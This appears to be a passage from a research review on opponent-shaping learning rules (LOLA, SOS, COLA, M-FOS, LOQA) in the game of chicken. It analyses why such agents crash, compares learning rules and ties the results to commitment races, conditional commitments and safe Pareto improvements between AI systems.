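which is 4/3 when α is 0.1. Each rider then averages −4/9 instead of 0, and that is also the average they measured over 300 training runs. The total grows without limit as α approaches 1/4, so riders who expect larger reactions from each other end up worse off.

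Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour arrogant. Each agent accelerates to enforce compliance, assuming that its partner will respond by easing off. The term describes a modelling error, not a motive. A LOLA agent accounts for its opponent's learning but not for being shaped itself.

The push would work on a naive rider, who would ease off a little after every step, so the LOLA rider could keep gaining while the naive rider lost. This is why arrogance is hard to get rid of by choosing better agents. Hutter trained LOLA agents and agents using Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), Letcher and colleagues' remedy, on the tandem game in every pairing. Two SOS agents earned more than two LOLA agents, but LOLA took advantage of SOS and was the better choice whatever the other side deployed, which made the choice of learning rule a prisoner's dilemma. In chicken, by contrast, a collision is so bad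 that the best response to a LOLA agent is to deploy an agent that yields.

In the tandem game, arrogant agents reach a stable compromise that is somewhat worse for both. Chicken has no such compromise, because in the stable outcomes of ordinary learning, one player gives way completely.

### Agents that can see each other's moves coming

Agents that can predict each other's choices might avoid crashing, since a player who sees the other coming straight at it can swerve. Hutter's agents can make such predictions, but two agents that always predicted each other would never reach a decision, so each must ignore its prediction at least once in a thousand rounds.

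Hutter started all four of each agent's probabilities close to 50%, where the update in the worked example is largest. He fixed the real learning rate at 1, varied the look-ahead rate over three orders of magnitude, and ran 100 training runs of 1,000 updates at each value. At low look-ahead rates, the agents behaved like naive learners, and one ended up yielding to the other. At high rates, both agents ended up going straight, whether the pair used first-order LOLA or first-order SOS.

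Hutter's main experiments used exact versions of both rules, and those pairs did not end up this way. The single-number version of the game shows how the approximation distorts a forecast. In the worked update, with a look-ahead rate of 1, the naive learner's step took it from 50% to 7.6%. For the same step, the straight-line approximation predicts a fall of 62.5 percentage points, to −12.5%. With a look-ahead rate of 10, it predicts −575%. An agent that expects such an impossible retreat also expects an enormous benefit from provoking it. Foerster and colleagues derived the first-order rule on the assumption that the opponent's step is small, and a high look-ahead rate breaks that assumption.

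### Why SOS crashes as well

The SOS result is the more surprising one, because Letcher and colleagues designed the rule to prevent arrogance. SOS multiplies the shaping term by a number between 0 and 1, which it recalculates at every update. Two safeguards limit that number:

- The whole update must never point against LookAhead, the rule that keeps own gain and anticipation but drops shaping. When shaping pulls the other way, SOS scales it down until the combined update agrees with LookAhead again.
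- Shaping must fade out as the agent's own gain approaches zero, so that it can't push the agent away from a point where ordinary learning would stop.

These safeguards work in the tandem game, where the SOS agents averaged 0. Neither agent can gain by changing its own action when x + y = 1, so the shaping term vanishes there and the agents stay put.

In chicken, the problem with SOS is that it uses LookAhead as its standard. Hutter points out that when both players go straight, each would gain by doing so less often, but LookAhead may not move them that way. LookAhead includes a forecast that the opponent is about to back off, and if the forecast retreat is large enough, going straight looks like the right reply. An SOS agent that checks its shaping against LookAhead then misses the error, because the same bad forecast affects both.

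The single-number version of the game shows how large this region is. If both agents go straight with the same probability p, above 1/4, LookAhead's update has the sign of

40η p²(1 − p)² − 1,

where η is the look-ahead rate. At a rate of 1, LookAhead tells both agents to go straight more often until they reach about 80%. At a rate of 10 the limit is about 95%, and at 100 it is about 98%. Two players who each go straight 95% of the time crash in nine rounds out of ten, and the standard that is supposed to restrain them still approves.

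The second safeguard takes effect too late. At even odds, own gain is −2.5, much larger in size than the 0.1 below which SOS scales shaping down (in the settings Letcher and colleagues recommend and Hutter used). LookAhead's update is +3.75 and shaping adds +31.25 in the same direction, so both safeguards leave the shaping term at full strength. An SOS agent's first step is therefore +35, the same as a LOLA agent's. Once both agents are in the flat region, own gain is close to zero, and the second safeguard removes almost all shaping. The remaining update points towards swerving, but it is as tiny as LOLA's and takes just as long to have any effect.

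Hutter's agents are more complicated than this, so the percentages don't apply to them directly. Letcher and colleagues proved that SOS converges to a stable point of ordinary learning if it starts close enough to one and its learning rate is small enough. The crash doesn't contradict their theorem, because agents that start at even odds, with a look-ahead rate many times their learning rate, meet neither condition.

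## Can a better learning rule avoid the crash?

Several learning rules avoid the crash, at least when both players use the same one. The published results don't show that any of them reliably gets two self-interested players to both swerve, and in some apparent successes one player may have yielded. Crashes are still common when the players use different rules.

### Calculating the opponent's step in full

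The simplest fix is to compute the payoff after the opponent's step exactly, instead of using LOLA's straight-line approximation. Willi and colleagues compared the two versions in an appendix on chicken, using the payoffs from Lu and colleagues' tournament, in which each player loses 100 in a crash and at most 1 otherwise. They set the learning rate and look-ahead rate to the same value, trying 0.04 and 0.5. At 0.5, first-order LOLA and SOS crashed, while exact LOLA swerved, as did higher-order LOLA, competitive gradient descent and COLA, which are described below. This was the only game in the paper in which exact and first-order LOLA learned to behave differently.

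The table shows why. It gives each agent's change in log-odds after the first update if both start at even odds, calculated from the published formulas with a rate of 0.5.

| Rule, used by both agents | First update | Each then goes straight | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order LOLA | +32.9 | almost 100% | Crash |
| SOS | +32.9 | almost 100% | Crash |
| Exact LOLA | +0.3 | 57% | Swerve |
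| Competitive gradient descent | −1.5 | 18% | Swerve |

Under every rule in the table, an opponent facing a 50% chance of a crash will want to back off sharply. First-order LOLA forecasts that the opponent's probability of going straight will fall by 153 percentage points, even though it starts at 50%, and attributes the fall to the agent's own push. Exact LOLA forecasts a fall to 0.2%. Pushing harder could hardly lower that, so the agent has almost no incentive to push. It still moves slightly towards going straight, but it stays in a region where later crashes can change its behaviour.

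This protection depends on the payoffs. In Hutter's game, with both rates at 1, an exact LOLA agent predicts that its opponent will still go straight 7.6% of the time. The opponent could therefore back off further, so the agent still has a strong incentive to push, and two such agents would crash in nearly every round for roughly 1,200 updates. A milder crash can thus make exact LOLA more dangerous, because it deters the opponent less and so leaves more of its behaviour to influence.

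Hutter's exact agents did better than this calculation suggests, perhaps because each had four adjustable numbers and could predict the other's moves. But agents still crashed in Lu and colleagues' tournament. If the tournament used the exact formula given in their paper, computing the step in full wasn't enough to prevent crashes.

### Making the two forecasts agree

Exact LOLA still models its opponent as a naive learner, which is wrong when the opponent is another LOLA agent. One response is to add levels, so that second-order LOLA assumes its opponent uses ordinary LOLA, third-order LOLA assumes its opponent uses second-order LOLA, and so on. If the updates converge as the order rises, each agent in the limit correctly predicts the other's step.

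The updates don't always settle down as orders are added. Willi and colleagues prove that in the tandem game, with a look-ahead rate of 1, the update roughly doubles in size with each order. In chicken, they measured the gap between the opponent's step that each rule assumes and the step an opponent using the same rule would take. Adding orders narrowed this gap at a rate of 0.01 but widened it at higher rates, and the switch came somewhere between 0.01 and 0.05.

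COLA skips the infinite sequence and looks directly for a pair of update rules that predict each other. Let f₁ and f₂ be the two agents' updates, θ₁ and θ₂ their current log-odds, and α the look-ahead rate. The rules are consistent if, for every θ₁ and θ₂,

f₁ = α × (slope in θ₁ of V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂))

f₂ = α × (slope in θ₂ of V₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂)).

Each agent takes the step that LOLA would recommend given the step the other actually takes. Willi and colleagues represent f₁ and f₂ as small neural networks. They sample pairs of log-odds between −7 and 7, measure the difference between the two sides of each equation, and adjust the networks to shrink it. They then use the finished rules to train two players.

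In chicken at a rate of 0.5, the mismatch was 0.03 for COLA, 475 for SOS, 2,330 for competitive gradient descent, and 4,320 for fourth-order LOLA. SOS crashed, but the two rules with larger mismatches swerved. So a consistent forecast isn't necessary for avoiding the crash in this game, and the chicken result is weak evidence that consistency kept COLA from crashing.

Competitive gradient descent is another way to get there. Each agent approximates the game near the current policies, finds the pair of steps that are best replies to each other in that approximation, and takes its own step from the pair. Under LookAhead, which assumes that the opponent will respond naively, both agents in the example would go straight more often, by +13. Under competitive gradient descent, each agent expects the other to anticipate too, so it predicts a smaller retreat by the other, and both back off by 1.5.

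The drawback is that this rule does no shaping. Willi and colleagues prove that its successive approximations are higher orders of LookAhead, not of LOLA, as previously claimed. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the rule ended in mutual defection, whereas LOLA had learned to cooperate. Not trying to influence the opponent removes one cause of the crash, but it also removes the benefit that made shaping attractive.

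### Consistent agents can still be arrogant

Researchers had suspected that LOLA behaves arrogantly because it relies on wrong assumptions about its opponent. Willi and colleagues tested this in the tandem game, where two naive riders stop at x + y = 1 and average 0.

They derive a family of consistent update rules for this game. One of these, at a look-ahead rate of 1, is

f₁ = f₂ = −½(x + y − 2).

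At x + y = 1, the consistent rule makes each rider push harder by half a unit, although neither could gain by changing only their own force. The riders reach x + y = 2 after one step and stay there, with an average payoff of −2. At a rate of 0.1, the corresponding rule settles at about x + y = 1.17, with an average payoff of −0.2, compared with −4/9 for first-order LOLA at the same rate. Consistency reduces the damage by more than half but doesn't remove it. Willi and colleagues also find this in their experiments, and describe the arrogance as a fundamental open problem for opponent shaping.

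Arrogance survives even when each agent correctly forecasts its opponent's step. A consistent agent still calculates how that step would change if its own force were different, and counts the change in its own favor. It does so prematurely, because the current forces have already determined the other rider's next step. Both riders make the same calculation, so both push.

Consistency also creates a coordination problem, because several rules can be consistent. In the tandem game at a rate of 1, the pair f₁ = f₂ = −2(x + y + 1) also satisfies the equations. A rider using one rule would mispredict a rider using the other. Willi and colleagues found that separate training runs gave very similar rules, but they trained f₁ and f₂ together. Two developers working apart would need to arrive at matching rules without joint training.

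### Practising against a copy

M-FOS learns by trial and error, so it has no forecast to correct and can train against another M-FOS agent just as it does against a naive learner. But when a game has several equilibria, the outcome of this kind of learning depends heavily on where it starts.

Lu and colleagues therefore start by having an M-FOS agent always face a naive learner, then gradually lower the probability of meeting one from 1 to 0, until the agent meets only M-FOS agents. They do this slowly enough for the agent to keep playing close to its best against the current mixture of opponents. They took the idea from the tracing procedure, a method of choosing between equilibria in which all players start from a shared belief about how a rational opponent behaves and repeatedly revise their strategies.

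This training produced the −0.01 that two M-FOS agents averaged in the chicken tournament. It is the clearest success of any repair against the crash, but the score says little about how the agents managed it, because only crashes bring the pair's average below 0. A score of −0.01 means that they crashed about once in 10,000 rounds. At least three patterns fit:

| What the pair learned | Both swerve | One yields | Crash | Average score |
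|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| A pure equilibrium, with each agent equally likely to get the better role | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| The mixed equilibrium | 98.01% | 1.98% | 0.01% | −0.01 |

The mixed equilibrium, where each player goes straight 1% of the time, matches the published score exactly. The others would match it too with a rare accidental crash. Lu and colleagues give only the score for chicken. For the prisoner's dilemma, they also inspected the final policies and found that M-FOS had largely learned tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

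The training schedule doesn't settle which pattern is likelier. Practice against naive learners teaches both M-FOS agents to go straight, so it can't by itself decide who gives way. The agents could have used their random opening policies to decide. Each one sees both players' last policies, and a rule such as "whoever opened more boldly goes straight" would work like the rule that the discoverer of a resource keeps it. One agent would then lose 1 per round to the other for the rest of the run, and the average would still be about 0.

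The same doubt applies to the swerving that Willi and colleagues report. Their plots for other games show payoffs averaged over runs. If they judged chicken the same way, they could not have told pairs in which only one agent swerved from pairs in which both did.

M-FOS also learned to avoid crashes with a partner going through the same training. Lu and colleagues did not test what happens when two companies each train an M-FOS agent only against naive learners and then let the agents meet. Each agent would have learned that going straight works, but would never have faced an opponent that keeps going straight.

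### Choosing how far to look ahead

Hutter asked whether the people who deploy the agents could reach a better outcome by choosing the look-ahead rate well.

With two exact LOLA agents, mutual swerving became the most likely outcome at some middle values of the look-ahead rate. It could still occur in a minority of runs, because Hutter counts "only the first swerves" and "only the second swerves" as separate outcomes. Mutual swerving was more common over a wide range of rates in a repeated version of the game, where agents could respond to the previous round. In the version with predictions, two SOS agents did not do significantly better than naive learners at any rate, and one always went straight while the other always yielded.

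This is probably because SOS is designed to settle at the stable points of ordinary learning. In the tandem game those points are the good outcomes, but in Hutter's chicken they are the two equilibria in which one player yields, so there is no reason to expect SOS to keep both players swerving.

Hutter then trained pairs of agents with different look-ahead rates for 1,000 updates, always with a real learning rate of 1, and recorded the payoff in one final round. The table gives the LOLA results for the agent named at the left.

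| Look-ahead rate | Against 1 | Against 3 | Against 10 | Against 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 22.50 | 9.80 | 39.99 | 39.60 |
| **3** | 33.00 | 21.17 | 39.39 | 38.80 |
| **10** | 0.00 | 1.00 | 19.94 | 9.83 |
| **30** | 0.40 | 1.20 | 29.43 | 19.66 |

A rate of 3 is the best choice against rates of 1 and 3. Against 10 and 30, a rate of 1 scored slightly higher, but the differences are within the margin of error. A player choosing among these rates therefore has little reason to pick anything but 3. If both sides pick 3, each can expect to score 21.17, with a margin of error of 3.75, compared with an average of 20 for two naive learners.

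The payoffs in the unequal pairings show why there is so little improvement. An agent with look-ahead rate 3 gets 39.39 against one with rate 10, which gets 1.00. In every unequal pairing, the two payoffs add up to between 39 and 43, close to the 40 a pair earns when exactly one player yields. Choosing a better rate mostly changes who yields. Once both sides have made the best choice, neither has an advantage, and each gets 40 about half the time and 0 otherwise. To do better than 20 on average, they would have to swerve together, which gives each of them 30.

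Both agents may have swerved in some of these runs. If two agents never crash and both swerve in a share *a* of runs, they average 20 + 10*a*. The average of 22.50 for two agents with rate 1 would then mean that both swerved in a quarter of runs, though the share could be anywhere from zero to about 60% within the margin of error.

In the prisoner's dilemma, Hutter's agents with a look-ahead rate of 3 earned 29.79 against each other, close to the 30 for full cooperation, so choosing a learning rule solved the problem there. Both people want their agents to reach the same outcome in that game, but in chicken each wants the equilibrium that the other dislikes.

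Still, the table shows no race towards ever higher look-ahead rates, which is good news. According to Hutter, an agent with a high rate assumes its opponent will keep moving a long way in its current direction, and this becomes a bad guess. The single-number version of the game suggests a further reason. From even odds, exact LOLA's first update is +1.2 at a look-ahead rate of 0.1, +10.5 at 1, and only +2.5 at 10. At a rate of 10, the agent expects its opponent to stop going straight almost completely whatever the agent does, so it sees nothing to gain by pushing harder. The best rate in that simple version may not be the best for Hutter's agents, but a rate that is too high weakens the push in both.

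### Later methods

Researchers have since moved away from differentiating through the opponent's learning step. *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that the opponent estimates how much each action is worth and chooses higher-valued actions more often. A LOQA agent works out how its own behaviour changes those estimates, and so the opponent's choices. For example, if it defects whenever the opponent defects, defecting becomes worth less to the opponent.

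This takes much less computation than differentiating through learning steps. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, LOQA learned something close to tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, where two players on a grid can take their own coins or each other's, two LOQA agents scored about 0.3 on average, compared with 0.35 for two players that always cooperate. Aghajohari and colleagues did not test chicken.

There is reason to expect trouble in chicken, since LOQA's assumption also predicts that an opponent will yield. In Hutter's game, going straight is worth 10 − 40p more to the opponent than swerving, where p is the agent's own probability of going straight. Under LOQA's formula the opponent then goes straight with probability

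1 / (1 + e^(40p − 10)).

This is 50% at p = 1/4, 12% at p = 0.3 and less than 0.01% at p = 0.5. A LOQA agent should therefore estimate a large benefit from going straight a little more than a quarter of the time, and two LOQA agents playing each other would each predict that the other will give way.

A later revision of *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tests its own learner against LOQA in repeated chicken, where each player loses 4 in a crash. A level-1 learner models its opponent as not reasoning about it, and a level-2 learner models its opponent as a level-1 learner. The level-2 learner prevailed over WoLF-PHC, which adapts quickly when losing and slowly when winning, but clashed with LOQA. An opponent that adapts quickly when losing should be easier to push around, because it backs off sooner when going straight leads to losses.

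The paper concludes that no fixed level of reasoning is best, and that the practical advantage comes from keeping several models of the opponent and choosing between them based on its behaviour. In principle this addresses the error behind LOLA's crash, because an agent that held "this opponent will yield" as one hypothesis among several would lose confidence in it after a few crashes. The agent would still have to decide what to do next. If its opponent used the same method, both might lose confidence and swerve at about the same time, or both might wait for the other to swerve.

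Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, remove the explicit learning model. They train sequence-model agents that choose each action from the whole history of the current game. Each agent plays half its games against another learning agent and half against players with randomly drawn fixed habits. The agent isn't told which kind it is facing, so it has to infer this from play and adapt within the game.

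They trained these agents on a 100-round repeated prisoner's dilemma and traced how cooperation developed. Agents that adapt within a game are open to extortion, in which a player rewards the other for cooperating but keeps most of the gains. When two agents that had learned to extort met, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and both ended up cooperating. Agents that trained only against other learners, or that could see whom they were facing, ended up defecting. Weis and colleagues also discuss Advantage Alignment, a 2024 method developed by a group that includes several of the LOQA team. They group it with the methods that build in assumptions about how the opponent learns, which become inconsistent when the opponent is learning-aware too.

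The route to cooperation that Weis and colleagues describe may not exist in chicken. In the prisoner's dilemma, an extortioner has to reward cooperation, because an opponent facing constant defection will also defect. Two extortioners therefore give each other some reason to cooperate. In chicken, an agent can make an adaptive opponent swerve by going straight every time, without giving it anything in return. If two agents both learned this, each would press the other to yield, but one would probably yield and the other would take the gains. Adapting within a game might at least limit the number of crashes, because an agent can respond as soon as it sees that the other isn't backing down.

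The broadest comparison comes from the tournament by Lee and colleagues, where T, R, S and P are 4, 3, 1 and 0. The two columns show each method's average score across its opponents after 50 matches, first without SHAPER in the tournament and then with it.

| Method | Without SHAPER | With SHAPER |
|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1.81 | 1.52 |
| LOLA-OM | 1.78 | 1.49 |
| Reciprocator | 1.70 | 1.56 |
| Naive learner | 1.64 | 1.53 |
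| M-FOS | 1.60 | 1.34 |
| POLA-OM* | 1.60 | 1.34 |
| SHAPER | | 1.35 |

M-FOS scored 3.91 against the naive learner, so its average against all other opponents must have been only about 1.0 to 1.1, roughly what it would have earned by yielding every time. With SHAPER included, the naive learner came second out of seven, ahead of every method designed to exploit it except Reciprocator.

These averages also give a minimum for how often the agents crashed. Any round without a crash pays the two players at least 5 between them, or an average of 2.5 each. The average over the whole field was 1.69 without SHAPER and 1.45 with it. If every pair of methods counted equally, at least 32% of rounds were crashes without SHAPER and at least 42% with it. Adding one more effective shaper left every method worse off, including the other shapers.

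Lee and colleagues also trained DUOS against a growing pool of strategies, a standard way to give an agent more varied practice. This made no detectable difference in chicken, where DUOS scored 1.52 with the extra training and 1.53 without it.

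## Is this the same problem as a commitment race?

It is only partly the same problem. Two shapers collide for the same reason that two parties in a commitment race do, which is that each tries to avoid yielding. But LOLA agents collide because each wrongly forecasts that the other will yield, while parties to a commitment race can collide even when both have judged the odds correctly. Better forecasts would therefore help LOLA agents more than parties to a commitment race.

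### Why commit before thinking?

The economist Thomas Schelling made the classic case for limiting one's own options in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, his short look back at the book, repeats its claim that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has to plan for it to stay. Similarly, a driver in a game of chicken who throws out the steering wheel can no longer swerve, and the other driver has to plan for that.

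In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) asks what happens when everyone understands this. He considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how the present situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating. It will also give in to a credible threat, because that is now its best option and the threatener's past behaviour doesn't count. Kokotajlo calls these agents both bullies and cowards. Reputation ordinarily restrains them, since a child who hands over lunch money today can expect the same demand tomorrow. That restraint can fail where the stakes are very high or reputation counts for little.

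Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control whoever commits later. Kokotajlo adds that "first" refers to how little a party has learned about the other when it commits, not to clock time. A party that learns of a commitment will adapt to it, so each party gains by committing before it has learned much. Thinking carefully about the other side can also reveal its commitment, so a party can gain by acting before it thinks. If both parties act on this reasoning, they commit in ignorance of each other, and their commitments may be incompatible.

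Kokotajlo illustrates this with two advanced AI systems that each resolve to resist bullies and punish them heavily. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other sets the limit at the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both solutions are standard formulas for dividing the gains from an agreement. Years later they meet, discover the difference, and end up in all-out war.

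Hutter's version of chicken is symmetric, so under both formulas both players swerve and get 30 each. Suppose player 2 instead gets 60 for going straight against a swerver, while player 1 still gets 40. The Nash solution, which maximises the product of the two players' gains over the crash payoff, is still 30 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Player 2 then goes straight while player 1 swerves in one round out of four, and both swerve in the rest, so player 1 averages 22.5 and player 2 averages 37.5. If player 1 has adopted the Nash solution and player 2 the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each will see the other as asking for too much. If both have also bound themselves to go straight against anyone who does that, they will crash in every round.

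### The race with numbers

Kokotajlo's post has no formal model, but a simple model with the original payoffs shows how well-informed players can get caught in a commitment race. Suppose each player can bind itself to go straight before the game, without knowing whether the other is doing the same. Both then see who is bound. A free player swerves against a bound one, and two free players play the mixed equilibrium, which gives each an expected payoff of 22.5.

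| | Player 2 waits | Player 2 binds itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 waits** | 22.5, 22.5 | 0, 40 |
| **Player 1 binds itself** | 40, 0 | −30, −30 |

The decision whether to bind is itself a game of chicken. In its mixed equilibrium, each player binds itself with probability 17.5/47.5, or about 37%. Both bind themselves and crash in 14% of encounters. Crashes between free players bring the total crash rate to 16%, compared with 6% when nobody can bind itself. Each player's expected payoff falls from 22.5 to 14.2.

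Each player knows exactly how likely the other is to commit and plays a best reply, so neither has made a mistake. Both are still worse off than they would be without the option to commit.

Wrong estimates of the other player's chance of binding make things much worse. Binding is the better choice for any player who thinks that chance is below 37%, so if both players put it at 20%, both bind and they crash every time.

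### How the two crashes differ

Two LOLA agents resemble those overconfident players, since each expects the other to back off. The two problems don't have entirely separate causes, because COLA agents, which forecast each other's steps correctly, still pushed too hard in the tandem game. But in chicken, the LOLA crash depended on a bad forecast. In the commitment model, accurate beliefs reduce crashes to 16% of encounters, and reducing them further would require the players to act differently.

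The two crashes also differ in how easily the players can get out. A learner that crashes has a reason to go straight less often and can act on it. Two LOLA agents taking small steps eventually stop crashing because one of them learns to yield. Two bound players lose 30 each in every round, even after both understand the situation. LOLA agents stuck where the gradient is flat are in nearly the same position, although nobody intended to bind them.

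Being able to back out also has a disadvantage. An opponent who knows that a player will eventually back out has a reason to wait, so against an informed opponent a reversible push wins less often than an irreversible one.

A commitment can also win without a crash if the other side learns of it in time, so an agent that could prove its commitments could avoid the early crashes that come with shaping. But when two agents are both shaping, those crashes warn each that the other isn't yielding, a warning they wouldn't get if they both bound themselves at the same moment.

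In both cases the winner exploits the fact that its opponent responds to it, and the opponent can protect itself by responding less. A learner that stops learning can't be taught to yield. A driver wearing a blindfold can't see that the other has thrown out the steering wheel, so the other gains nothing by doing it. If both drivers wear blindfolds, the risk of a crash is the same as in ordinary chicken. The risk is higher if one wears a blindfold and the other has already thrown out the wheel in the hope of being seen.

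### Is it a race to look further ahead?

Hutter found that LOLA agents did best with a middle look-ahead rate of 3 rather than the highest rate, which is not what we would expect if shaping were a contest of foresight. SOS agents showed a similar pattern. One with a rate of 1 got nothing against one with a rate of 3, but averaged 37.59 against one with a rate of 30.

When SOS agents with rates of 1 and 3 played each other, the agent with rate 3 moved towards going straight whatever it predicted the other would do, and the agent with rate 1 learned to swerve. The winner did better by ignoring information it could have had about its opponent's next move. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, LOLA agents continued to act on their predictions almost all the time, which sustained cooperation.

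This is what we would expect from Kokotajlo's argument. Prediction helps two players who want the same outcome and only need assurance, but in chicken, a player who acts on its predictions can be made to yield. If there is a race between shapers, the advantage therefore goes to whoever commits first or most firmly.

The matches between LOLA and M-FOS also support the advantage of being first, since the winner changed once M-FOS could learn its opening policy. But no agent in these experiments could choose to move sooner with less information. The experimenters fixed the order of moves, and both players updated at the same pace. The results support Kokotajlo's premise that being first is an advantage, but they don't test his further claim that agents would cut short their own thinking to be first.

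### Commitments with conditions

A player could avoid the trap by making its commitment depend on the other's. Hutter traces this idea to work from the 1980s and 2000s in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing. Suppose a player in the running example submits a program that swerves if the other program is identical to it and otherwise goes straight. Two players who submit this program get 30 each. A player who switched to a different program would face an opponent going straight and get at most 0, so mutual swerving is now an equilibrium.

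The weakness is that two programs that differ by a single character will both go straight. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a mismatch lowers each player's payoff from 30 to 10. In chicken it lowers each payoff from 30 to −30, so a careless version of the remedy causes the crash it was meant to prevent.

Later designs depend on the other program's behaviour instead of its text. Hutter describes a 2019 design by Oesterheld that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability and otherwise copies its prediction of the other player's move. Two such programs always swerve in chicken, even if their code differs in harmless ways. But against an opponent that always goes straight, the program also goes straight nearly every time, which is the worst reply in chicken, although copying a defector is a good reply in the prisoner's dilemma.

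Programs that read each other also leave the original dispute unresolved. Suppose player 1's program goes straight in nine rounds out of ten and swerves in the tenth if player 2's program does the reverse, and always goes straight if player 2's program does anything else. Player 1 then averages 36 and player 2 averages 4, which player 2 prefers to the 0 it would get by refusing. The same construction supports any division that gives each player more than 0. Each player wants the other to have to match its program, and the first to publish has the advantage that Schelling described.

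In its 2026 research agenda on bargaining between AI systems, the Center on Long-Term Risk considers a simpler kind of condition. Two systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either sees the other's. In chicken, the equivalent would be two players who each insist on going straight in 60% of rounds. They would crash in at least a fifth of rounds, and if they never both swerved, each would average 10, half what they would get by taking equal turns.

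Each system could instead promise to withdraw its demand if it proved incompatible with the other's. The Center doubts that this is enough, because each may fear that the other will see the promise and demand more. In the running example, a player who announces "I will go straight unless you are bound to go straight" gives the other player a reason to bind itself, and gets 0 once the other does so.

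A waiting period before commitments take effect might prevent some accidental crashes. If both players learn during that period that they have committed to going straight, one still has to withdraw, and each would prefer that the other did. The delay helps if the players only want to avoid a mistake, but much less if each expects the other to withdraw first.

### Making the crash less costly

Safe Pareto improvements change what happens if nobody yields, without changing who yields. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. The Center informally defines a safe Pareto improvement as a change to how agents bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. For example, two parties could agree to bargain as they would have anyway, but to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one if they fail to agree.

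In the running example, suppose the cars have automatic brakes that stop them just before impact, leaving each driver no worse off than if they had swerved. The crash payoff rises from −30 to 0, so two bound players each gain 30 per round. Two players at the mixed equilibrium crash in one round out of 16, so each one's average payoff rises from 22.5 to 24.4 if both still go straight only a quarter of the time.

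That proviso is hard to meet. With a crash payoff of 0, going straight is never worse than swerving and is better against a player who swerves. If both players adjust to the new payoffs, the only symmetric equilibrium is for both to go straight every time, and both get 0. The brakes would then leave each player 22.5 worse off per round. They help only if both players keep driving as though the crash were real.

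For learning agents, this suggests training them on the old crash payoff while their owners suffer only the new one. Surrogate goals work similarly. An agent builds a successor that also cares about something new and harmless, slightly more than it cares about the original goal, so that anyone making threats prefers to threaten the harmless thing. The successor gives in exactly as often as before, but if the other side carries out a threat, the original goal is unharmed.

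Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, develop safe Pareto improvements that rest on commitments other parties can verify afterwards. As the Center describes their set-up, the players choose a token game and a rule that turns each of its outcomes into an outcome of the real game. For example, two drivers could play chicken on a simulator and agree to settle any simulated crash by tossing a coin over who yields on the road. The toss would give each driver 20 on average, instead of the −30 from a real crash, and each could check afterwards whether the other had honoured it.

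Each party still needs a reason to join. The Center lists the worry that others will bargain harder once failure is cheap, which is what went wrong with the brakes. It considers two possible safeguards:

- Participation independence: an agent makes the same demands as it would if the other had not joined the scheme.
- Foreknowledge independence: an agent makes the same demands as it would have made if it had known in advance that the other would not join.

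Suppose a developer builds an agent that goes straight 40% of the time against every opponent, whether or not the opponent has joined. This agent satisfies the first safeguard. But if the developer would have chosen 25% had there been no safety net to count on, the agent fails the second safeguard, and it will crash more often against opponents who never joined. The Center hasn't settled whether the second safeguard is necessary.

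The parties might also disagree about which improvement to adopt. Player 1 might want the simulated crash settled by a coin toss, while player 2 wants it settled in its own favour, which is another game of chicken. According to the Center's summary, DiGiovanni and colleagues proved in 2024 that, under certain assumptions, agents will each prefer to adopt an improvement that leaves nobody worse off than if they had conceded completely. In Hutter's game a player who concedes gets 0, so with this guarantee both players would get at least 0 instead of −30.

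The proof assumes that agents commit independently and can verify how others would have behaved in different circumstances. It also makes assumptions about what agents believe about those who refuse to take part. The Center says unpublished work suggests that the core argument still holds when agents don't commit independently, though it hasn't yet checked this precisely. Verifying counterfactual behaviour looks harder, because a developer would have to show that its agent would have been no bolder if the other side had refused, and nobody can observe that from the play.

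Safe Pareto improvements help more than the other remedies here when both players are determined to go straight, because neither has to yield. The players have to arrange them in time, since a driver bound to go straight without exception, in a car without brakes, has nothing left to negotiate. The Center expects advanced AI systems to adopt safe Pareto improvements by default, but it worries that early systems or their developers might make crude commitments that rule them out. It plans to test whether current models recommend such commitments.

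### Staying open to revision

A party that commits early may not have thought of everything that matters. *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), a post, addresses this problem for updateless agents, which follow the plan they would have chosen before learning anything about their particular situation. Such an agent is hard to coerce, because learning of a threat doesn't change its plan. The post adds an exception for an agent that becomes aware of a possibility it had never considered. That agent switches to the plan it would have chosen at the start if it had known of the possibility.

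The post gives the example of a game of chicken in which Alice plays someone who predicts her policy and moves first. An ordinary predictor swerves if Alice will go straight whatever happens, but goes straight if she will swerve on seeing the predictor go straight. Alice therefore plans to go straight regardless. The predictor goes straight anyway, and it occurs to her that some predictors, which the post calls crazy, always do.

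Whether Alice should now swerve depends on the probability she would have given to crazy predictors at the start. With the post's payoffs, she should swerve if it is above 1/10. In the running example, the threshold is 4/7. Going straight regardless earns Alice 40 against an ordinary predictor and −30 against a crazy one, while planning to swerve if the predictor goes straight earns 0 against both. If c is the probability of a crazy predictor, going straight regardless has an expected payoff of 40 − 70c, which is below 0 when c is above 4/7.

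Suppose that, on reflection, Alice would have put c at 60%. Holding firm would be worth −2 on average, so she swerves and gets 0. But an ordinary predictor can foresee this, go straight to make her think of crazy predictors, and take 40 from her. The post accepts that its preferred rule leaves Alice exploitable in this way, on the grounds that she is still following the plan she would have chosen with a fuller view of the possibilities.

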